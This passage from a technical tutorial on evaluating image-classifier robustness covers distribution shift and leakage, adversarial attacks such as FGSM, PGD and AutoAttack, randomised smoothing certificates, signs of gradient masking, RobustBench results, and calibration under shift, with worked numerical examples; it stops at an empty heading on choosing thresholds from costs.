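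The link between performance on familiar and shifted data can also fail for other performance measures. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in which the label mix of each data source changes, and found no strong correlation between worst-group accuracy on familiar and on shifted data. However, the comparison used only five training runs, too few to give much evidence that there is no correlation. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examined perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct output. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with performance on familiar data. On shifted data the correlation was positive, and one of the checkpoints with the worst perplexity had the highest accuracy.

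For language models, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success on one shifted test set predicts success on another. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other data sets. Two of the models trained on the SNLI data set show the problem:

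| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 have similar familiar accuracies, but OPT is 16 points better on SciTail and OLMo2 is 20 points better on PAWS, where OPT does no better than guessing. Boglioni and colleagues also predicted each checkpoint's shifted accuracy from its familiar accuracy and correlated the prediction errors between test sets. The correlation for the same pair of test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another. Some of these reversals may be noise, since each model had only three training runs, but the differences in the table are much larger than the variation between runs.

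Accuracy on familiar data is still a reasonable way to shortlist models when nothing is known about the shift, but it is weak evidence about how a model will perform on a particular group of patients, or which of two close models will do better at a new site. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together cannot test whether a model relies on spurious correlations. This is a good reason to avoid such benchmarks when comparing methods for removing those correlations. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how well it works on the hospital's own patients, which requires a representative sample of them, whether or not the two accuracies rise together there.

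### Leakage and artificial shifts

Tuning a model on a shifted test set spoils the test, as does tuning on the test perturbations or having the same patient's scans in both the training and test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the standard protocol for testing models on new domains may itself leak information about the test data.

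Holding out individual cases is not always enough to prevent this. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Some methods tune the detector on images from one unfamiliar data set and report results on other images from the same set. A detector can then score well just by learning to recognise that data set. Across a series of methods, the reported results improved, but results on data sets held out in full did not. The test set should therefore hold out whatever will be new in use, such as whole hospitals if the model will be used in new hospitals.

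Artificial shifts, which include reweighted data and the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C, are easy to create and repeat. But in 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues compared many ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial shifts often carried over little, or not at all, to natural ones. Moving a model to a new hospital, for example, can change the scanner, the patients and the labelling habits together, while an artificial shift usually changes one of these and keeps the original labels. If a model fails under a realistic artificial shift, the team has a specific weakness to investigate, but even a model that passes needs testing on labelled cases from the new hospital.

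## Searching for worst-case perturbations

An adversarial test measures how accurate a classifier remains when someone changes each input in the most harmful way that a stated limit allows. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, define that change as the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the input, y its correct label, L a loss such as log loss, ‖δ‖ the size of the perturbation and ε the perturbation budget. The share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy. (The same kind of search can target the model's confidence and leave the label alone.)

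Computing this maximum exactly is impractical for most large networks, so testers use a search procedure, called an attack. If an attack finds no harmful perturbation, one may still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes a model seem more robust than it is.

### Norms and budgets

A norm measures the overall size of a list of changes as a single number. The table applies three common norms to a perturbation that raises one feature by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4.

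| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any feature | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | the straight-line distance moved | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 |

For CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ budget allows each of the 3,072 pixel values to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Changing them all by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single pixel value by half its range, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other excludes, so a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated.

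Many harmless-looking changes exceed both budgets. Rotating a picture of a car by 5 degrees, as in AESIA's example, changes many pixels near edges by far more than 8/255, so an ℓ∞ test does not cover it.

As with noise, tabular data needs a separate limit for each feature. If the recorded area in the house-price model can be wrong by up to 1 square metre and the age by up to 10 years, the worst error in the predicted price is 3 × 1 + 10 = 13 thousand euros.

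### Why passing a noise test says little about the worst case

Random errors of the same size changed the predicted house price with a standard deviation of 10.4 thousand euros, not far below the worst-case change of 13 thousand, but that model has only two features.

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its features, with weights w. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change each feature by at most ε, and lowers the score most by moving every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker does best by changing each feature in proportion to its weight, again against its sign, and the score falls by ε‖w‖₂. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses both directions to build its attacks.

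Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each feature gives the score a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, because upward and downward contributions mostly cancel. With 3,072 equal weights and σ = ε, the worst ℓ∞ change is √3,072, or about 55, times that standard deviation. (The earlier ratio of 96 was for evenly spread noise, whose standard deviation is only ε/√3.)

If an image's score lies 10 of these standard deviations above the decision threshold, no realistic number of random draws would change the label, but an attack that moves each pixel value by 18% of ε would.

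The two tests can also disagree in the other direction, as they do for the function g(x) = x1 + 2·x2 + x1·x3. At the origin with ε = 0.1, the worst change is 0.31, so no perturbation within the budget can push the score below the threshold of −0.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 pushed it below the threshold in 1.3% of draws, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and each of those draws moved some feature by more than 0.1. The smallest ε that can change the decision is 0.158.

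### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, treats the network as if it were linear near x. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every feature by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Suppose the loss of g rises as its score falls. At the origin, the derivatives of g are 1, 2 and 0, so FGSM lowers x1 and x2 by 0.1, leaves x3 unchanged and reaches a score of −0.30. The worst-case score is 0.01 lower, but FGSM doesn't reach it because x3 has no effect until x1 has moved.

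Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the result back inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each feature to within ε of its original value. For images, it also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.05, PGD finds the worst case for g in three steps:

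| Step | x1 | x2 | x3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.305 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.31 |

A network's loss has many local peaks, and PGD can stop at a low one. Testers therefore run it from random starting points within the budget and keep the most harmful result. They also need enough steps for the step size they choose. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with ε = 8/255, steps of ε/10 and runs of 20 and 100 steps. Twenty such steps can move a pixel all the way from −ε to +ε, while twenty steps of ε/100 would cover only a tenth of that range.

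Better accuracy under noise and one-step attacks may not carry over to PGD. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, trained a network to keep each class in its own part of the internal representation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was more accurate than an ordinary network under Gaussian noise and FGSM, but about the same under 20-step PGD. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge this, but their introduction still lists adversarial attacks among the tests on which the method does better, and the PGD result is a good reason to drop that claim.

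### AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on settings chosen by the tester, who is often also the inventor of the defence. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises log loss (also called cross-entropy, hence CE)
- APGD-DLR, the same search with a loss built from ratios of differences between the model's raw class scores
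- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help and uses no gradients

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

The second loss matters for very confident networks. Suppose a network gives the correct class a raw score 10 points above that of the only other class. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the correct class's score is about 0.00005 in size, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the sign. Multiplying all the raw scores by 10 changes no prediction, but the gap becomes 100 and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the network is as fragile as before. APGD-DLR still works because the ratio it uses does not change when the scores are rescaled.

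*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a sample run on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a network trained to resist attacks. The network classified 46 images correctly without an attack, 29 under basic PGD, 27 under APGD-CE and 26 when APGD-DLR was added. Robust accuracy therefore fell from 58% to 52% only because the attack changed. Fifty images are enough to show that the attacks differ in strength, but the standard error of the robust accuracy is 7 points.

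*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by over 10 points. The late-2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* includes four defences that scored 89% to 94% on clean images but 1.35% or less under AutoAttack.

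### Randomised smoothing: a certificate from noise

A noise test can give a worst-case guarantee if the analyst also changes the classifier. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. The result is a new, smoothed classifier. If the most common label has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier gives that label to every input within an ℓ2 distance of

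R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which turned accuracies into points on a normal distribution in the section on shift. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof bounds how far p can fall when an attacker moves the input by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the same p at x, p falls most for the one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. There it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts a point back into a share. In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces p from 0.90 to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 0.50, where the label can change. Because p falls less for every other classifier, the radius holds for any underlying network.

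This is the two-class bound, which assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one other label. If the most likely other label has a probability of only 0.05, a more general formula gives a radius of 0.73.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies and therefore replaces it with a lower confidence limit. The table uses σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence.

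| Noisy copies | Copies with the most common label | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The third row shows that the number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. If the lower limit is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate. The 99.9% confidence level applies to each input separately, so on average up to 10 of 10,000 certificates may be false.

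The certificate covers the smoothed classifier at one input, not the original network. The certified label may be wrong, so a test should count an image only if its label is both certified and correct. The radius can also be smaller in other norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees only about 3/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, because changing all 3,072 values by that amount produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.64.

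Smoothing requires many runs of the network for each prediction, and noise of σ = 0.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 obscures much of the image. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p but usually lowers p.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

Many evaluations fail because of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist close to the input but the model's gradients do not lead an attack to them. The signs below are useful for reviewing both one's own tests and other people's.

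| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above zero at a very large ε | An attacker with that much freedom should succeed almost every time. | Raise ε to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. |
| Accuracy rises as ε rises | A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation. | Plot the whole curve, and start each search from the best perturbation at the previous ε. |
| FGSM succeeds more often than PGD | Many steps should do at least as well as one. | Plot the loss at each step, then change the step size and add restarts. |
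| Accuracy still falls when the number of steps doubles | The search stopped too early. | Add steps and restarts until the accuracy levels off. |
| Noise or a gradient-free attack breaks images that PGD could not | The gradients are misleading. | Run Square Attack, and try perturbations made on a similar, undefended model. |
| The model rounds or otherwise discretises its input | The gradient is zero almost everywhere. | Use a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients. |
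| The same input gets different outputs | One gradient reflects one random draw. | Average the gradient over many draws, and repeat the final test. |

The large-ε check uses a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, and on CIFAR-10 that label is right for 10% of them. Accuracy above 10% therefore proves the attack failed. A result between 0 and 10% is weaker evidence of failure, because a classifier that ignores its input scores 10% under any attack.

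A robustness curve from a working attack should fall steadily as the perturbation size increases. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports this pattern for PreActResNet-18 networks trained against a ten-step attack. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11%, about the level of guessing, at 32/255.

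Diffusion purification is a recent example of the problem with random outputs. It adds noise to an image, then uses an image-generating model to remove both the noise and any adversarial perturbation. Talluri describes a 2025 study that found the method's reported robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and used enough random draws. Even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

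AutoAttack can miss perturbations too. Talluri cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A defence with an unusual component therefore needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that component. Certificates depend on correct software, and the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

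### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, reduces the risk of gradient masking by restricting which models can enter. A model must in general have non-zero gradients, and it must make predictions without randomness or an optimisation loop. These rules exclude most of the defences that merely make gradients hard to use, but they also exclude randomised smoothing.

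Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 defended models in its four adversarial tracks in July 2026, the newest from 2024. The table's best robust accuracies come from RobustBench's records. The last column gives Bunzel's average gap in clean accuracy between defended models and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, which he could calculate for 90 of the 186.

| Track | Models | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average loss of clean accuracy |
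|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 85.0% | 95.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 59.7% | 78.6% | 8.5 points |

On the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, the PGD-trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The best figure was 65.9% in late 2020 and has been 73.7% since 2024. The track has no newer entries, but papers from 2026 still report their own AutoAttack results, so the leaderboard is no longer a reliable guide to the best current defence.

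The top rankings also depend on the attack. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, and MeanSparse comes first in all four tracks, with 75.3% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget. RobustBench records the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has achieved, which for MeanSparse is 73.1%. In every track, RobustBench's figure for MeanSparse is 2 to 3 points below Bunzel's, and another model ranks first. Someone probably found an attack that works better against MeanSparse than AutoAttack does, although neither source explains the difference.

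Bunzel's gaps are approximate because he took the ordinary models' accuracies from papers and model libraries with different training recipes. RobustBench's ImageNet entries allow a closer comparison. An ordinary ResNet-50 is 76.5% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s are between 55.6% and 64.0% accurate on clean images.

### Does adversarial robustness carry over to other changes?

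Training a model against one type of attack may not protect it from another. In 2023, Sihui Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Talluri reports that average robustness had improved, but the models did worse than random guessing when each was scored by its worst result.

Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy under corruptions. Croce and colleagues applied the most severe fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Over the full set of CIFAR-10 corruptions, however, adversarial training helps on average. The ordinary network is 73.5% accurate, and three other ℓ∞-trained networks on the leaderboard score between 76.8% and 82.8%, although they also differ from it in architecture or training data.

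A common explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise and blur destroy, and more on coarse contrast, which fog weakens. If so, simpler training methods might work equally well. Two entries with the same architecture support this. A network trained with Gaussian noise added to half of its images scored 85.0% on the corruptions, and one trained with a relaxed form of adversarial training scored 84.1%. The best network designed for corruptions reached 92.8%.

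For medical images, Mouton and colleagues found a larger benefit. They trained networks with and without TRADES on five data sets of small images, then tested them on versions corrupted by changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images in all five data sets and raised accuracy on corrupted ones in all but the pneumonia chest X-rays. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, on two of the data sets.

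| Images | Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

On these figures, adversarial training gives a net benefit if more than about 37% of the tissue slides, or 24% of the retinal scans, are as badly corrupted as the test images. Few clinics would tolerate that much corruption. Mouton and colleagues also did not train any network on images with these corruptions, which might give the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. Their images were only 32 pixels wide.

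Their other experiment helps explain why clean accuracy falls. They took training images that a network classified correctly, perturbed each one until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, nearly every image now had the wrong label. A new network trained on this set still reached 59% accuracy on the original tissue slides, where random guessing gets 11%. The tiny patterns that attacks exploit therefore carry information about the class, and a network that learns to ignore them loses that information.

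Adversarial training can also increase a model's reliance on spurious features, which match the label in the training data but not everywhere. Mazda Moayeri and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022, and Wang and colleagues worked out when it happens in a simple case. Wang and colleagues use data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it in a fixed share of cases. They train a linear classifier, perturb its training data with a one-step attack, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test both classifiers on data where the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label.

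When the spurious feature was strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered test accuracy. ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate or when the core feature was easier to learn. The norms differ partly because they divide the perturbation differently between the features. If the core feature has three times the weight of the spurious one, an ℓ2 attack moves the core feature three times as far as the spurious one, while an ℓ∞ attack moves both equally and so does relatively more damage to the weaker, spurious feature.

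Wang and colleagues confirmed these results only on synthetic data, partly because it is hard to measure how easy each feature is to learn in real images. A team therefore can't predict whether adversarial training will help or hurt under a given shift, and has to compare models trained with and without it on labelled cases from the shifted population.

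## Checking confidence and decision thresholds under perturbation

A perturbation can make a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted label, misleading even when the label stays the same. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters whenever people act on the confidence, as when a clinic sends every scan with confidence below 80% to a radiologist.

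### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total.

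Suppose a two-class model makes 200 predictions, half with confidence 0.9 and half with confidence 0.6. On clean data, the confidence in each half matches the fraction of predictions that are correct. When the inputs are corrupted, the model makes more mistakes but its confidence stays the same.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right, clean | Right, corrupted | Gap, clean | Gap, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
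| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0.1 |

ECE rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so reporting average confidence minus accuracy as well is useful. Here the difference is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, so the model is overconfident.

For two classes, the Brier score averages (1 − confidence)² over correct predictions and confidence² over wrong ones. A common version sums the squared errors for both classes, which doubles these values. In the example, the score rises from 0.165 to 0.255. A group with confidence c and accuracy a contributes a(1 − a) + (c − a)², and only the second term measures calibration. That term accounts for 0.025 of the rise, and the other 0.065 comes from accuracy in each group moving closer to 50%.

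The two measures can rank models differently. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can be calibrated without being informative. A model that gave every clean prediction in the example a confidence of 0.75 would also have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.188.

ECE also depends on the bins. If the 0.9 group were right 80% of the time and the 0.6 group 70%, two bins would give an ECE of 0.10, but a single bin would give 0 because the errors cancel. Too many bins inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 200 predictions with confidence near 0.8, and the analyst divides them among ten bins of 20, ECE will average about 0.07 by chance. The analyst can estimate this chance level by simulating right and wrong answers from the model's confidences.

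Some analysts use bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of predictions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes its bins as equal-number in the results but equal-width in the methods, which makes its exact values hard to reproduce, but it reports the same patterns with 15, 25 and 50 bins.

### Temperature scaling

The most common fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the predicted label never changes. The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled data held out from training.

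With two classes, dividing the raw scores by T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. A confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.55. In the example, T = 2 would lower ECE on corrupted data from 0.15 to 0.05 but raise it on clean data from 0 to 0.10. An analyst with only clean data would choose T = 1, since the model is already calibrated on that data, and ECE on corrupted data would stay at 0.15.

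### Does calibration get worse under shift?

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that the neural networks of the time were overconfident and that temperature scaling largely corrected this. Two years later Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods on shifted images, text and advertising data. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew, and temperature scaling fitted on clean data often failed even under moderate shift. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, were the most robust to shift.

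Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared three newer image networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs on ImageNet, 95 corrupted versions of it and two natural shifts. On clean images, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNetV2, which repeated the original data collection, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

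The newer networks' improvement comes from two errors that cancel. The networks are underconfident on clean images, and, like older networks, they lose less confidence than accuracy when images are corrupted. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on clean images. If blur lowers these to 70% and 66%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 4. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the smaller drop in confidence. For EVA, scaling made ECE worse by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no scaling.

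The comparison on ImageNet-A, the second natural shift, is less fair. Its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and one of the three older networks was a ResNet-50. That network's poor calibration on ImageNet-A is partly a result of this selection.

Lehmann and colleagues found severe overconfidence in models for satellite and aerial images. They froze 16 networks and trained a linear classifier on top of each for four data sets. Eight of the networks were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The table shows average ECE for the two pretrained groups. Severity 3 is the middle of five levels of artificial cloud.

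| Pretraining images | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 3, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The temperature was fitted on 400 clean images per data set, so it could not correct for clouds. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, to 0.108. Clean results were also nearly useless for choosing a network for cloudy images, because the ECE rankings on clean and cloudy images had a correlation of only 0.07.

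Average accuracy over the 16 networks fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, where cloud covers the whole picture. Images at severity 5 may not show enough to determine the right answer, which would make them an unfair test of accuracy, but they can still test calibration because a calibrated model would have low confidence when cloud hides the ground.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite networks stay confident because their internal representations barely respond to corruption. Their evidence is a correlation across networks that also differ in size and design. The representation in one satellite network, Panopticon, responded similarly little, yet Panopticon was the least overconfident network of all.

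*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of remedies, using 420 models trained on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners and new camera locations. For a single model, the most reliable remedy was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the ordinary calibration images, about one for every ten, before fitting the temperature. The target for these pictures is an equal probability for every class, which raises T and lowers confidence. This worked about as well as a more complicated method designed for shift, but on several tasks it made calibration worse on familiar data, as T = 2 does in the example.

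Roschewitz and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and that ensembles of three models improved calibration further. Calibrating each member before averaging, without the texture images, worked best for ensembles.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. The satellite classifiers started with an ECE near zero, so they had no underconfidence to offset a loss of accuracy. Even ConvNeXt's 9 points of underconfidence would have offset little of a 50-point loss. ECE rose with corruption again when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, so the benefit on ImageNet depends on training and not on the architecture alone.

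Training length may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the minimum came at epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same architecture if they stopped training at different points.

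A team with no examples of the expected shift has reason to prefer a slightly underconfident model, if it can tolerate more unnecessary referrals on ordinary data. With even a few hundred labelled examples from the new setting, the team can measure the gap between confidence and accuracy and fit the temperature on those examples.

### Attacks that change confidence but not the label

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes an adversarial search that changes a model's confidence without changing its predicted label. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so a test of robust accuracy does not detect the attack.

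In the clean example, 150 of the 200 predictions are right. An attacker who raised every confidence to 0.99, or lowered every one to 0.51, would increase ECE from 0 to 0.24. An attacker who knew the right answers could increase it to 0.62 by lowering the confidence of right predictions to 0.51 and raising that of wrong ones to 0.99. Whether such large changes are possible depends on the model and the perturbation budget.

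*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on this damage. The Brier score is easier to bound than ECE because it is an average over separate predictions, so the worst case for each prediction gives the worst case overall. If no attack within the budget can move a confidence in the example by more than 0.1, the Brier score can rise from 0.165 to at most 0.241. ECE is harder because changing one confidence can move a prediction into another bin and alter the averages of both bins. Emde and colleagues bound ECE by solving an optimisation problem approximately, so their ECE bounds are weaker guarantees than their Brier bounds.

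In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that predictions were more likely to be poorly calibrated for the inputs most vulnerable to ordinary attacks. Making the target labels less certain for those inputs during training improved calibration, even under distribution shift.

### When perturbed copies add information

A prediction that changes after a slight rotation of the image may deserve less trust. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether an analyst can learn anything from this instability beyond what the model's confidence already shows. They applied six mild changes to each image (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) and computed a consistency score from how often the label stayed the same and how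 much the confidence moved.

They used the AUROC to measure how well each score separates right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On clean images, across 16 combinations of network and data set, consistency reached 0.819 and plain confidence reached 0.876. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

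The reason lies in the margin, the difference between the two highest raw class scores. Kalita and Singh prove that a perturbation can change the label only if

margin ≤ √2 × ‖change in the raw scores‖.

For example, raw scores of 4 and 1 have a margin of 3. If a rotation changes them to 3 and 2, the change has length √2, so the right-hand side is 2, which is less than the margin, and the label cannot change. The model's original output already contains the margin, so perturbed copies can add information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same original scores. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement distinguished right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

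The consistency score helps when the input has already distorted the model's confidence. On images with added noise, where the models were badly overconfident, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the single most useful check because it removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score did slightly worse than the margin.

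Combining consistency with confidence raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same corruption. The gain fell to 0.002 when they fitted it on other families of corruption. A team would therefore need labelled examples of the shift it expects to get the larger gain, and could use those examples to recalibrate the model instead.

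Consistency also separated clean images from attacked ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.37 for confidence at a budget of 2/255. At 8/255, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.02. The comparison at 8/255 overstates the advantage of consistency, because an AUROC of 0.02 means that attacked images nearly always had *higher* confidence than clean ones, so flagging unusually high confidence would have given 0.98. Neither rule is safe against an attacker who knows about it. When the attack also aimed for stable predictions, the consistency score fell to 0.09 at a budget of 4/255, although the share of successful attacks fell from 98% to 6%.

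In practice, the margin inequality can be used to set a decision threshold. Kalita and Singh measured how far the six changes moved the raw scores on unlabelled calibration images and set a margin threshold from the results. The method guarantees that at most 5% of all images will both exceed the threshold and change label under one of the six changes. In their results, 23% of images exceeded the threshold, and far fewer than 5% did both. But the guarantee depends on new images resembling the calibration images, and it doesn't cover larger changes.

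### Choosing a threshold from costs

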